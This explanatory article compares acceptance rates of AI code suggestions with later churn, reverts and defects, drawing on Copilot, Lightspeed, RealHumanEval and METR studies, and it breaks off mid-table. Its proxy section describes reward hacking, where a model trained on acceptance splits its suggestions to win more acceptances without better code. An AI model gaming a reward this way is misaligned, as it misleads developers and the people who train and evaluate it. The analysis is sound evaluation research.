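# AI Code Suggestions: Acceptance Rates Compared with Later Churn, Reverts and Defects

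## How acceptance, churn, reverts and defects are measured

AI code suggestions are snippets of code that a language model offers a developer inside the editor. The developer can accept, reject or ignore each one. GitHub Copilot is a widely used example. These tools log the suggestions they show and how the developer responds. Vendors use this data, known as telemetry, to compute an acceptance rate, which is the number of suggestions accepted divided by the number shown. Companies treat the rate as a sign of quality, and some vendors also train their models on developers' decisions about the suggestions.

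A developer decides whether to accept a suggestion in seconds, usually before running the code, but a fault may take weeks to appear. Researchers therefore also track whether someone soon rewrites code after it enters a project (churn), undoes it (a revert) or has to repair it (a defect). How well acceptance predicts these outcomes has to be tested with data, and the answer matters most when a company trains a model to get more of its suggestions accepted.

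### From ghost text to a logged decision

When a developer pauses while typing, the assistant sends the surrounding code to a model and displays the model's suggestion as dimmed "ghost text" at the cursor. In Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, Tab accepts the whole suggestion and Escape dismisses it. According to Microsoft's *Inline suggestions from GitHub Copilot in VS Code*, a developer can also accept only the next word or line. The same guide describes "next edit" suggestions, which propose a change elsewhere in the file. Pressing Tab once moves the cursor there, and pressing it again accepts the change.

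*When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) used the Copilot logs of 535 programmers at Microsoft. For each event, the log held the time, the action, the prompt sent to the model and the suggestion. The tool logged a rejection if the programmer simply kept typing, so the entry was the same whether the programmer had read the code and found it wrong or had never looked at it.

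In earlier work, Mozannar and colleagues asked 21 programmers to review their sessions and label what they had been doing when each suggestion appeared, for a total of 1,096 suggestions. A statistical model predicted acceptance correctly 61.9% of the time without those labels and 83.6% of the time with them. Acceptance therefore depends on what the developer is doing as well as on the code. Response time is a cruder indicator, and *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) treats any rejection within 0.3 seconds as a blind dismissal.

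### The acceptance rate and its variants

The basic formula is

acceptance rate = suggestions accepted ÷ suggestions shown

GitHub's *Glossary* (2024) divides acceptances by suggestions shown and counts full and partial acceptances together, so accepting one word of a long block can count as much as accepting all of it. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* divides by accepted plus rejected suggestions instead, which leaves out any suggestion with no recorded decision. Mozannar and colleagues report 33,523 acceptances out of 168,807 suggestions shown, which is 19.9%, yet they give the rate as 21.4%. Leaving out suggestions with no recorded decision would raise the rate, but it may not explain the difference.

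The unit of counting matters more. Suppose an assistant shows ten suggestions: eight single lines of 20 characters and two six-line blocks with 40 characters per line, for a total of 20 lines and 640 characters. Anna accepts only four of the single lines, and Ben accepts only the two blocks.

| Counted per | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion | 4 of 10 (40%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Line | 4 of 20 (20%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
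| Character | 80 of 640 (12.5%) | 480 of 640 (75%) |

By the usual measure Anna is twice as satisfied a customer as Ben, although Ben took six times as much code.

Acceptance is even harder to count in chat windows. According to GitHub's documentation for Copilot's usage reports, clicking the Copy button counts as an acceptance, but copying with Ctrl+C does not. Each block of code counts separately as generated, but an acceptance adds only one to the total, however many blocks the prompt produced. Edits by agents count as lines "added" but not as lines "suggested", so dividing lines added by lines suggested can give a figure above 100%. GitHub nonetheless tells customers that a high acceptance rate for inline suggestions means the suggestions are relevant and useful.

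None of these variants records what the developer does after accepting a suggestion, and accepting is often the quickest way to get text into the file for editing. Some vendors' researchers have therefore checked accepted suggestions again later. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022), a study of Copilot users, also counted completions that were still in the file after 30, 120, 300 and 600 seconds, either untouched or "mostly unchanged", meaning that edits amounted to less than 33%. *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024) covers an assistant for Ansible, a language for automating computer administration. Users accepted 65.92% of its suggestions, but the rate fell by about a quarter, to 49.08%, when the researchers excluded suggestions that users then deleted or heavily edited.

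### What approval means when an agent writes the code

A coding agent edits files and runs commands by itself. It often submits the result as a pull request, a proposed set of changes that becomes part of the project when someone merges it. A person can give approval when the agent changes a file, when it asks permission to act, and when the pull request is merged.

Visual Studio Code offers Keep and Undo buttons for file changes in some kinds of session. Microsoft's *Review and revert agent changes* explains that the edits are already on disk before the developer presses either one. Marking a file for the next commit (a saved set of changes in the project's history) automatically keeps its pending edits, and one older type of session, which Microsoft is retiring, has a timer that can keep them after a delay. A "kept" edit may therefore be one that nobody has read. Sessions with the Claude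 and Codex agents have no Keep step, and the developer compares versions instead.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions with its coding agent start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, and that users approve 97% of the prompts that do appear. In August 2026, the company began replacing the prompts, by default on most plans, with an automated check that blocks actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. The check does not assess the quality of the code.

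Anthropic also tested 1,053 paid testers by showing each of them one clearly dangerous command among ordinary prompts. Only 13.6% refused it, and the share dropped to about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts. The company published these numbers to justify a product decision, and the testers were not working on their own projects. Users do reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, but an approval given 97% of the time still provides very little information about any single action.

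*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), an independent survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, supports this. In the survey, 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully read most or all of the generated code, the figure was 61%, not significantly lower than for the rest. The sample was not representative, and respondents described their habits from memory. But the result suggests that developers who read code carefully can still approve actions without close review, so a log of approvals is a poor measure of how closely anyone read the code.

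Merging a pull request looks like a weightier decision, and a human account almost always makes it. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) attributes only 0.24% of merges to an agent or bot, and in most of those cases a person had finished reviewing first. It is harder to establish how much people read before merging. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) reports a manual inspection of 364 merged agent pull requests, 79.1% of which showed no visible exchange of feedback and no commits by a reviewer. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) reports that the account that submitted the pull request also merged it in 77.51% of agent cases, against 57.63% of human ones. Even a recorded review may not come from a person. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 57.63% of the agent pull requests that received any review had reviews only from AI tools, and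 8.08% had reviews only from people.

A maintainer can merge a change without comment, so someone may still have read a pull request that has no recorded review. The trend is also disputed. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, the usual level for human work. In 40.1% of agent pull requests, however, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had started the agent. Agent code gets more independent review than human code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not.

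A recorded approval can also hide how a reviewer and an agent divided the work. *Who Approved This?* (2026) reports an interview with an engineer at a financial technology startup who has an agent read the code line by line, checks its findings and then decides whether to approve. The platform records all of this as one approval.

### Reading the later history of code

Nearly all measures of later churn, reverts and defects come from version control, usually Git, which stores a project as a sequence of commits and records the author, date and changed lines of each.

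**Churn** is code that someone changes or deletes soon after it was written. To measure it, researchers compare successive versions with a "diff" program, which lists added and deleted lines, and count the new lines that change again within a set window. GitClear, a code-analytics company whose reports of rising churn prompted much of the later research, uses two weeks. Retention is the same information turned round: the share of code still unchanged after a stated time. (Studies that follow code for months often compare groups by a hazard ratio, the relative chance that a line changes at any given moment.)

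Churn is a misleading measure of code quality because developers also rewrite good code, for example to add a feature that a customer requested. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, cite work by Sawada and colleagues in which later commits to AI-generated files mostly extended features, while those to human-written files mostly fixed bugs. A churn count alone would not distinguish these changes. Bulk changes also distort churn. In earlier work by Rahman and colleagues, the share of human-written lines that later changed rose from 30.1% to 50.3% when they included third-party and machine-generated files, which projects tend to replace wholesale. Low churn can mislead too, since bad code that nobody uses can remain unchanged for years.

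**Duplication** is code that repeats other code in the project. Detection tools split files into lines or smaller units, such as names and operators, then search for matching runs above a minimum length. The researcher chooses this length, which largely determines how much duplication the tool finds. Duplication is a concern because a developer may later fix one copy and miss the others. But some repetition is harmless or even deliberate, as in test files and standard configuration, and a strict matcher will miss copies with renamed variables.

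**Reverts** are later changes that undo earlier ones. Git's revert command by default writes a message that names the undone commit, so a text search easily finds most reverts made this way. The search misses cases where a developer removes the code by hand and describes the change as a cleanup. A team may also revert sound code because it has postponed a release or dropped a feature. Some reverts undo an earlier revert and restore the original code.

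**Defects** are faults in the code. The standard method for tracing one to its origin is SZZ, named after its inventors' initials. It starts from a commit that fixes a bug, identified by a linked bug report or words such as "fix" in the commit message. It then uses Git's "blame" function to find the earlier commit that last touched the lines the fix changed or deleted, and treats that commit as the source of the bug.

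Each step can go wrong, and Rahman and colleagues gather estimates of how often. In one study of five projects, 33.8% of bug reports were misclassified. Up to 15% of bug fixes also contain unrelated changes, whose lines SZZ then treats as faulty. Line-level blame correctly identifies the commit that introduced a piece of code in 75% to 91% of cases. If a fix only adds a missing check, SZZ has no old line to trace.

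Many studies skip the tracing and count corrective maintenance, meaning later changes that repair faults, by classifying commit messages by keyword. Rahman and colleagues describe how this can fail for AI code in particular. Coding agents often sign commits with a line beginning "Co-authored-by", which matched a keyword rule that searched for "auth" to find security work on authentication. This raised the apparent share of preventive changes to agent code to 29.7%, against 18.8% for human code, and accounted for most of the gap.

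### What a trustworthy proxy must do

A reward signal is the number that a model is trained to increase. Acceptance is a convenient one because users supply it for free, in large quantities, while they work. Mozannar and colleagues describe the usual method, which treats each acceptance as a preference for the suggestion over no suggestion, trains a second model to predict the chance of acceptance, and uses that prediction as the reward. They also warn that acceptance is subject to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In machine learning, this failure is called reward hacking, where a model raises its reward, even without intending to, in ways that do not serve the reward's purpose. Suppose each line of a six-line block has an independent 90% chance of being right. The first line is then right 90% of the time, but the whole block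 is right only 53% of the time. A model that offers one line at a time will therefore collect more acceptances, though the developer gets the same code and is interrupted six times instead of once.

Acceptance is a trustworthy stand-in for quality only if it predicts the later outcome for the same code. Averages over teams or companies cannot show this, because a team with a high acceptance rate and little churn may just have easy work. Researchers have to follow individual suggestions from the editor into the project's history, but they can seldom link the two records because telemetry tends to stop at the editor and Git does not normally mark which lines came from a suggestion. Even if the records were linked, rejected suggestions never enter the project and so have no later history to compare. Researchers can only look for differences among the suggestions that developers accepted.

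The other test is whether acceptance still predicts lasting code after the model is trained on acceptance. Suppose an assistant's users accept 30 of every 100 suggestions, and 80% of the accepted code is still there a month later without a repair. That makes 24 lasting suggestions. The vendor then trains the model on acceptance, and the rate rises to 40 in 100, but only 60% of the accepted code lasts the month. Acceptance has risen by a third, but the number of lasting suggestions is still 24, and the number that developers will soon repair or replace has risen from 6 to 16.

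## What editor telemetry shows about accepted suggestions

Editor logs rarely follow a suggestion for longer than a few minutes, but they cover far more decisions than any experiment could. Much of the acceptance rate's reputation comes from one early analysis, in which researchers at GitHub compared editor logs with developers' opinions of their own productivity.

### The study that made acceptance rate a headline metric

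For *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, Albert Ziegler and colleagues emailed a survey in early 2022 to 17,420 users of Copilot's free technical preview. They reported 2,631 responses in the paper's introduction and matched 2,047 of them to four weeks of usage logs. The main correlations use data from about 1,780 people, roughly a tenth of those contacted. Respondents accepted slightly more suggestions than Copilot users as a whole.

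The survey asked how far people agreed with 12 statements, on a scale from 1 to 5. Typical statements were that Copilot helped them finish tasks faster or made coding less frustrating. The researchers averaged each person's answers into one productivity score. Only one statement was about code quality, and it said that the developer's code was better than it would have been without Copilot. Nobody tested or reviewed the code, so the score measured self-reported productivity.

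Over the four weeks of logs, the average respondent saw 1,872 suggestions and accepted 504 of them, or 27%. Copilot later checked the accepted suggestions for edits, measured by Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. At the last check, after ten minutes, 48% of accepted suggestions were still untouched and 76% were mostly unchanged (less than 33% edited). Developers had therefore deleted or substantially rewritten about a quarter of the accepted suggestions by then.

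Acceptance tracked productivity better than these retention figures did, which was the opposite of what Ziegler and colleagues expected. They had reasoned that a developer spends time reading a wrong suggestion and then more time removing it. The table shows how strongly several measures correlated with the productivity score, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

| Measure, per user | Correlation with reported productivity |
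|---|---|
| Accepted ÷ shown (acceptance rate) | 0.24 |
| Mostly unchanged after 30 seconds ÷ shown | 0.23 |
| Unchanged after 600 seconds ÷ shown | 0.17 |
| Mostly unchanged after 30 seconds ÷ accepted | 0.07 |
| Mostly unchanged after 600 seconds ÷ accepted | 0.04 |
| Unchanged after 600 seconds ÷ accepted | 0.00 |

The second and third rows look like respectable results for retention, but they already contain the acceptance rate, since for any user

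retained ÷ shown = (accepted ÷ shown) × (retained ÷ accepted)

The last three rows cover only what happens after acceptance, where the relationship almost disappears. When the researchers added 30-second retention to a statistical model that already included acceptance rate, the model's predictions did not improve significantly.

Acceptance rate is a weak predictor of reported productivity. The correlation between the two was 0.24, so a linear relationship with acceptance rate accounts for only about 6% (0.24 squared) of the variation in reported productivity.

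Ziegler and colleagues were surprised that retention did so badly, and suggested that a rough template a developer can rework may be more useful than a perfect but obvious line. They also noted that accepted code soon becomes part of the file, so people stop crediting or blaming Copilot for later edits. Developers who like the tool may also accept more of its suggestions and rate it more highly, whatever the code is like. The study could not rule this out, since it measured acceptance and ratings at about the same time and varied neither.

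The researchers acknowledged that a developer who accepted 80% of suggestions by accident, because of a faulty Tab key, would not be more productive. They warned that a tool could probably raise its acceptance rate just by splitting its suggestions into smaller ones. They recommended using acceptance rate to compare small changes to a model, but not as the only criterion of quality. Their results came from a single early model, and people may respond differently to longer or faster suggestions.

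GitHub's blog post *Research* was less cautious. In it, a member of the Copilot team reported that acceptance rate had the strongest connection with productivity and that developers did not much mind reworking a suggestion if it gave them a suitable starting point. *Communications of the ACM* published a later version of the study, *Measuring GitHub Copilot's Impact on Productivity*, in 2024. Keep Coding's summary in *What is the real effect of GitHub Copilot on developer efficiency?* adds that junior developers reported larger gains than others and accepted more suggestions.

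### Acceptance rates in large deployments

In *Sea Change in Software Development*, the largest published analysis, Dohmke, Iansiti and Richards (2023) treated the link between acceptance and productivity as settled. They examined the logs of 934,533 Copilot users and found that users accepted nearly 30% of suggestions. Citing the earlier survey, they used acceptance rate as their indicator of productivity and described the 30% as real productivity gains. Dohmke was GitHub's chief executive at the time. A footnote mentions ongoing research into whether developers rely too much on acceptance rates, but the paper's conclusions do not depend on the answer.

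Acceptance rates rose as users gained experience with Copilot. According to ITPro's *GitHub*, a news report on the analysis, users accepted 28.9% of suggestions in their first three months and 32.1% in the next three, with the rate near 34% in the sixth month. Dohmke and colleagues attribute the rise to growing trust and skill. Some of the rise may have occurred because people who disliked Copilot stopped using it, leaving those more willing to accept its suggestions. Users may also have accepted more suggestions because they checked them less closely as they grew used to them.

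In *Experience with GitHub Copilot for Developer Productivity at Zoominfo*, Bakal, Dasdan and colleagues (2025) describe a rollout to more than 400 developers at a business-data company. They found productivity hard to measure directly after short use, so they followed GitHub's recommendation, based on the 2022 survey, to use acceptance rate. Over 26 days in November and December 2024, the developers accepted 33% of suggestions but only 20% of the suggested lines.

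Developers accepted a third of the suggestions but only a fifth of the suggested lines, so the average acceptance added about 40% fewer lines than the average suggestion contained. Developers may have preferred short suggestions, or they may have taken only the first part of long ones, since Zoominfo counted a partial acceptance as a full one. Either way, the acceptance rate makes Copilot's contribution look larger than the line count does. Acceptance rates were about 30% for the company's four main programming languages, including Python and Java, and lower for web-page markup, style sheets and database queries.

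*Intuition to Evidence* (2025) reports on DeputyDev, an assistant that a company introduced for its own engineers. Its acceptance rate rose from 4.7% to 38.0% in six months and then held at 35–38% while the volume of generated code grew a thousandfold. Only about 4% of engineers used the coding tool in its first month, so the starting figure reflects a small group. A stable acceptance rate also cannot show whether the accepted code worked, although the paper treats it as evidence of sustained quality.

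For comparison, *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* collects acceptance rates for tools that Google and Meta built for internal use.

| Tool | Share of suggestions accepted | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot, technical preview, 2022 | 27% | *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* |
| Copilot, first year on general sale | about 30% | Dohmke and colleagues |
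| Copilot at Zoominfo, late 2024 | 33% (20% of lines) | Bakal and colleagues |
| DeputyDev, 2025 | 35–38% | *Intuition to Evidence* |
| Google's internal tool | 25% single-line, 34% multi-line | *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* |
| Meta's CodeCompose | 22% | *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* |

Bakal and colleagues noted that their acceptance rates matched those of other companies with different tools, and wondered why. The range is narrow considering how much the underlying models differ. One plausible reason is that each tool's makers adjust when it interrupts and how much text it offers until users find the interruptions tolerable. That would tend to make acceptance rates similar even if one model wrote much better code than another.

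By 2025, some advisers on AI coding tools had lost interest in acceptance rate. In LeadDev's *The rise* (2025), Laura Tacho of DX, a firm that measures developer productivity, said the rate was useful early on for finding out whether the assistants could help at all. Tacho now advises strongly against using it as a key measure of productivity, and the measurement framework Tacho co-wrote leaves it out. In the same article, Yonatan Arbel of the software company JFrog said developers whose managers track the rate may accept suggestions just to look productive. A vendor that trained on those acceptances would be training partly on suggestions accepted for that reason.

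### Who accepts, and when

Even without such pressure, the acceptance rate varies with the developer as well as the code. Dohmke and colleagues sorted Copilot users into fifths by how active they had been on GitHub before they started using the tool. The least active fifth accepted 31.9% of suggestions and the most active 26.2%. The researchers took this to mean that less experienced developers benefit more. It could equally mean that they are worse at spotting faults, and the logs would look the same in either case. GitHub activity is also only a rough guide to experience, since a veteran whose employer keeps its code elsewhere would be classed as inexperienced.

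A difference of this size can distort comparisons over time. If a tool's users all came from those two groups, and the share of suggestions shown to the least active developers grew from 20% to 80%, the overall acceptance rate would rise from 27.3% to 30.8% with no change in the model. A vendor that released a new version during the same months could easily attribute the increase to the model.

Time of day appears to work in a similar way. Among users in the United States, Ziegler and colleagues found acceptance rates of 23.5% at weekends and 23% on weekday evenings and nights, against 21.2% during working hours. Once the researchers accounted for each user's habits, the hour itself made almost no difference, which counts against the idea that people accept more suggestions because they are more relaxed outside the office. The rate depended more on whether users were coding at their usual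 times. People who normally worked only on weekdays accepted fewer suggestions on the rare weekends when they wrote code, so the higher weekend average came mainly from different people, perhaps working on personal projects that were easier to complete automatically. Bakal and colleagues also saw the rate rise at weekends but could not explain it. A change in who was working may be the reason there too.

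Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, tested a wider range of influences on acceptance. They used about 66,000 log entries from 113 developers working on 12 projects at a large technology company over six months. For each suggestion, they measured developer and project activity over the previous seven days, along with details of the suggestion and the editor. They compared accepted suggestions with rejected ones and counted a difference only if it was statistically significant and large enough to matter in practice.

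Developers were notably more likely to accept a suggestion when they had recently accepted a high share of earlier ones, or when acceptance was common in their project. They were also more likely to accept when they had longer gaps between suggestions, which may mean that frequent interruptions discourage acceptance. The suggestion's length, its similarity to the code above it, the time of day, and whether it appeared on a working day made no significant difference.

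Jiang and colleagues used the features that did differ to train a small neural network that predicts whether a developer will accept a suggestion before the tool displays it, without reading the suggested code. The network was right 97.3% of the time on later data from the same company, but the published scores imply that developers accepted only about one suggestion in ten in that period, so always predicting rejection would have been right about 90% of the time. On a test set with equal numbers of acceptances and rejections, the network was right 92.2% of the time.

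The most useful input was the editor version. Removing it cut accuracy on the balanced test by 9.6 percentage points, while removing the developer's past acceptance ratio cut it by 3.9. Developers on older versions accepted more. The company does not disclose which model produced each suggestion, but it confirmed that newer editor versions generally came with newer models. The company's explanation is that a model trained on older code becomes less useful as software libraries change. With only 113 developers, though, the version number may also help identify the developer, for instance by picking out a team that updates late.

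Jiang and colleagues had no measure of correctness, so these results do not show that developers ignore the quality of a suggestion. They acknowledge that the factor likely to matter most, whether the code matches what the developer intends, cannot be observed when the suggestion appears. Accepted suggestions went to developers whose past suggestions had been longer and slower to arrive, and the researchers conclude that people will wait for better code. That conclusion goes further than their data, because the length and waiting time of the individual suggestion made no significant difference. The pattern may only reflect differences between developers.

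This result is a problem for anyone who wants to use acceptance as a reward. If a program can predict most decisions from the user's history, then much of the variation in acceptance carries no information about the code. A vendor can partly solve this by assigning users to two models at random, which balances habits between the groups. The vendor can then compare acceptance rates fairly, but still won't know why people accepted.

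### What the log misses at the moment of acceptance

Whether a developer accepts a suggestion depends partly on what they are doing when it appears. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) had 21 programmers solve coding tasks with Copilot, then watch recordings of their screens and give each stretch between two logged events one of 12 labels. The labels included checking a suggestion, writing new code, looking up documentation and not thinking about the code at all. Adding these labels made acceptance much easier to predict.

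One label was "deferring thought for later", meaning the programmer accepts a suggestion without fully checking it and plans to check it later. Mozannar and colleagues explain that a programmer may accept ghost text simply to read it with normal colouring, or may accept several lines in order to judge them together when Copilot offers one line at a time. The log then counts a success before the programmer has decided whether the code is good. The researchers' estimate of the time programmers spent on suggestions nearly doubled when it included checking after acceptance and other activity that ordinary metrics miss.

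Mozannar and colleagues' test of how well these labels predict acceptance was fairly strict in one respect, because it used programmers whose data had been left out of training. However, some of the 21.7-point improvement in accuracy may come from labels that already contained the answer. Participants chose the labels after the session, when they knew what they had accepted, and the label for deferred thought describes an acceptance by definition. The same group also used Copilot logs to design a method for hiding suggestions that a programmer would probably reject. That method cannot use the labels, since an editor has no record of what a programmer is thinking.

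### Initial and strong acceptance

If programmers often accept suggestions before checking them, looking at the file again later should reveal many of the ones they then rejected. Ansible Lightspeed's measure of acceptance includes such a second look. In *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service*, Priyam Sahoo and colleagues at Red Hat and IBM analysed 62,099 suggestions shown to 3,910 people who had used the service on more than one day. They excluded one-time users, who might only have been trying toy examples.

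The researchers defined "strong acceptance" as a case where the user accepts the suggestion, doesn't delete it afterwards, changes less than 50% of it, and leaves its critical parts alone. In Ansible the critical part is the module name, which determines what action the task performs and which settings may follow. If the module is wrong, the rest of the suggestion probably is too. The researchers compared each suggestion with the text the user ended up with, and sorted the 40,938 initial acceptances as follows.

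| What the user did after accepting | Suggestions | Share of acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| Left it unedited | 24,811 | 60.6% |
| Changed less than half, same module | 5,672 | 13.9% |
| Changed less than half, different module | 306 | 0.7% |
| Changed half or more | 2,713 | 6.6% |
| Deleted it | 7,436 | 18.2% |

Only the first two rows count as strong acceptances, which is why the rate drops from 65.9% to 49.1%. Sahoo and colleagues called the initial rate misleading because it counts suggestions that users keep and suggestions that they delete equally. Users deleted nearly one in five of the suggestions they accepted. The researchers could not tell why from the logs, but suggested that grey text is hard to review in the editor, so people accept it and delete it after a closer look. Some users may also have been trying out different task descriptions and discarding the results.

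About 74% of Lightspeed's accepted suggestions passed the stricter test. In Copilot's figures from 2022, a similar share, 76%, were mostly unchanged after ten minutes. The match may be a coincidence, since the tools and thresholds differ. Still, it suggests that an ordinary acceptance rate overstates what developers keep by roughly a third, even over a very short period.

Lightspeed's rates look high compared with those of general-purpose assistants, which its makers attribute to its focus on a single language. How people use it probably matters too. A Lightspeed user describes a task in plain English and presses Enter to get the code, whereas Copilot usually offers a suggestion whenever the developer pauses. Developers are more likely to accept code they have just asked for than a suggestion that interrupts their thinking. So neither the initial nor the strong rate is a fair basis for ranking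 Lightspeed's model against Copilot's.

Strong acceptance can also undercount useful suggestions. Users changed the module name in 1,710 of the suggestions they had accepted, but in 346 of those they only shortened the full name, which was correct and followed the official style advice. Counting all 346 as successes would raise the strong acceptance rate by only about half a percentage point. A more serious problem, raised by Ziegler and colleagues, is that a suggestion can be a useful starting point even if the developer rewrites most of it. In at least 211 cases, Lightspeed users had reorganised a suggestion into a larger structure, which the researchers took as a sign that it was incomplete but not necessarily wrong.

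The opposite error is harder to detect. If a user misses a fault and leaves the suggestion unedited, the check records a strong acceptance. Lightspeed's telemetry only compares text and does not record whether the finished task ran correctly on the user's machines.

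## Controlled experiments that compare acceptance with results

Editor logs show what developers accept, but seldom how long the finished work took or whether it was correct. Experimenters can measure both by giving programmers set tasks, timing them and running tests on their code. Assigning the tools at random tends to even out differences in skill and habit between the groups. However, most trials of coding assistants compare programmers with and without a tool, and report little about acceptance. The main exception is a study that compared several models on the same tasks.

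### Acceptance and measured speed in RealHumanEval

*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested seven models with 243 people in a web-based code editor built for the study. About 80% of the participants were computer science students, and 11% worked in software development. Each had 35 minutes to solve as many Python tasks as possible from a set drawn from a pool of 17. The tasks included writing short algorithms, changing existing code and reshaping data tables. A task counted as complete only when the code passed tests that the participant could not see.

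One group worked without AI. The others had either suggestions in the editor or a chat window, powered by GPT-3.5 or by one of two sizes of CodeLlama, an open model for code. The researchers added another chat group, with GPT-4o, after the original random assignment. The models received the task description only if the participant typed it in, since a real assistant also has to infer what the developer wants. All these models are now obsolete, so the times and acceptance rates no longer describe current tools, but the comparison between the two measures is still useful.

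Participants accepted 11.3% of the 5,204 suggestions shown. Participants without AI took an average of 400 seconds per task. The table covers the three models that the researchers tested both in the editor and in chat, and the times combine both settings.

| Measure | GPT-3.5 | CodeLlama-34b (larger) | CodeLlama-7b (smaller) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted | 15% | 5% | 9% |
| Chat replies copied | 35% | 27% | 29% |
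| Helpfulness rating, out of 10 | 5.09 | 3.3 | 4.19 |
| Time per task compared with no AI | 78 seconds less | 64 seconds less | 10 seconds more |

GPT-3.5 was the best of the three models and had the highest acceptance rate, but the acceptance rates of the two CodeLlama models were in the wrong order. Programmers accepted the smaller model's suggestions almost twice as often as the larger model's, even though the larger model saved them about a minute per task and the smaller one saved them no time.

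The reversal is weak evidence because a gap in acceptance as large as the one between the two CodeLlama models would appear about one time in five by chance alone (p = 0.19), and only GPT-3.5's time saving was statistically significant. The chat groups provide stronger evidence. People who chatted with the larger CodeLlama finished tasks 22.8% faster than those who chatted with the smaller one (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 38.7%). The two groups copied almost the same share of replies, so the copy rate did not reflect this improvement.

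No model significantly changed the number of tasks people completed. Readers can therefore use the study to compare acceptance with speed, but it provides little evidence about whether higher acceptance goes with more correct work.

Participants' comments suggest why the larger CodeLlama was unpopular. Of the comments from people who used it in the editor, 54% mentioned a lack of context, compared with 32% for the smaller CodeLlama and 28% for GPT-3.5. Some suggestions were in the wrong programming language. In chat, the larger CodeLlama took about ten seconds to reply, twice as long as the other models. A developer can dismiss a suggestion in the wrong language almost at once, though, so developers can reject many of a model's suggestions without losing much time.

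Mozannar and colleagues also checked whether accepted suggestions were still in the code, unchanged, after 15, 30 and 60 seconds. Suggestions from GPT-3.5 and the larger CodeLlama survived more often than those from the smaller CodeLlama, which is consistent with the time savings. But the sample was small. If each model produced about a third of the suggestions shown, people accepted fewer than 90 from the larger CodeLlama.

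Retention after acceptance matched measured speed here, but it had almost no relationship with self-reported productivity in the survey of Copilot users. The findings may differ because the studies measured different outcomes. In RealHumanEval, the models' helpfulness ratings followed the same order as their acceptance rates, and the researchers concluded that acceptance tracks how helpful people find a model but not necessarily how well they perform with it. If so, a survey of how productive people feel would show a stronger link with acceptance than with retention, even if retention predicted results better.

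Three models are too few to estimate how strongly acceptance correlates with speed in general. The participants were also mostly students solving short puzzles, and they did not have to maintain the code.

### Experienced developers working on their own projects

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in a far more realistic setting. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects were demanding and averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed real work they needed to do, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

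A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on each task. The developers had already defined the tasks, so they could not make AI look better by splitting the work into more pieces. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with AI not allowed. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

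Developers had also forecast how long each task would take without AI. The researchers used that forecast to adjust for difficulty:

log(time taken) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI)

Here AI is 1 for tasks randomly assigned to allow AI and 0 for the others, and α, β and δ are estimated from the data. The estimated change in time due to AI is e^β − 1, or 19%, so tasks took longer with AI. Without the adjustment, the average times differed by 34%, partly because the AI tasks happened to be somewhat harder.

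The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Even experienced people working on familiar code misjudged whether the tool had made them faster or slower, which is a reason to be cautious about any study that uses perceived productivity to validate acceptance rates.

The developers accepted less than 44% of what the AI generated. This figure covers the 13 who used Cursor subscriptions supplied by METR, and is based on Cursor's records of lines suggested and accepted. All the developers said they had to modify AI code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to clean it up. One described accepting generated code and then doing "a lot of simplifying".

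In the survey, 75% of the developers said they read every line of AI code. On 44 tasks where AI was allowed and the screen recordings were usable, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output and another 4% waiting for it. A 19% slowdown means about 16% of the time on AI tasks was extra (0.19 ÷ 1.19), so review and clean-up cannot account for all of it. Developers also spent time writing prompts, and some worked through several failed attempts before giving up. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a single problem with AI, then discarded the changes and wrote the code by hand.

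An acceptance rate doesn't measure the time lost to each rejection, so dismissing an obviously irrelevant line counts the same as giving up after an hour of failed attempts.

Becker and colleagues saw no obvious difference in quality between pull requests made with AI and those made without it. After a colleague had reviewed the pull request, developers worked on the task for another 15 minutes on average with AI and another 9 without, a difference that was not statistically significant. These projects have strict standards, and all the developers said they submitted only high-quality work, so they probably dealt with most of the faults before anyone else saw the code. A team that looked only at its merged code would have missed the time this took.

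METR did not report whether developers who accepted more of the AI's output were slowed down less. With acceptance data from only 13 people, such a comparison would have been very imprecise. The trial shows that developers can accept a substantial share of AI output and still lose time overall, but not which accepted changes helped.

After the study, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor. Some said the work was less tiring with it, and others may have felt the same. Continued use, like acceptance, can reflect benefits other than speed.

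### METR's later trial

The 19% slowdown applies to tools from early 2025, and newer evidence suggests it no longer holds. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks. By then, many were using coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

| Group | Estimated change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
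|---|---|---|
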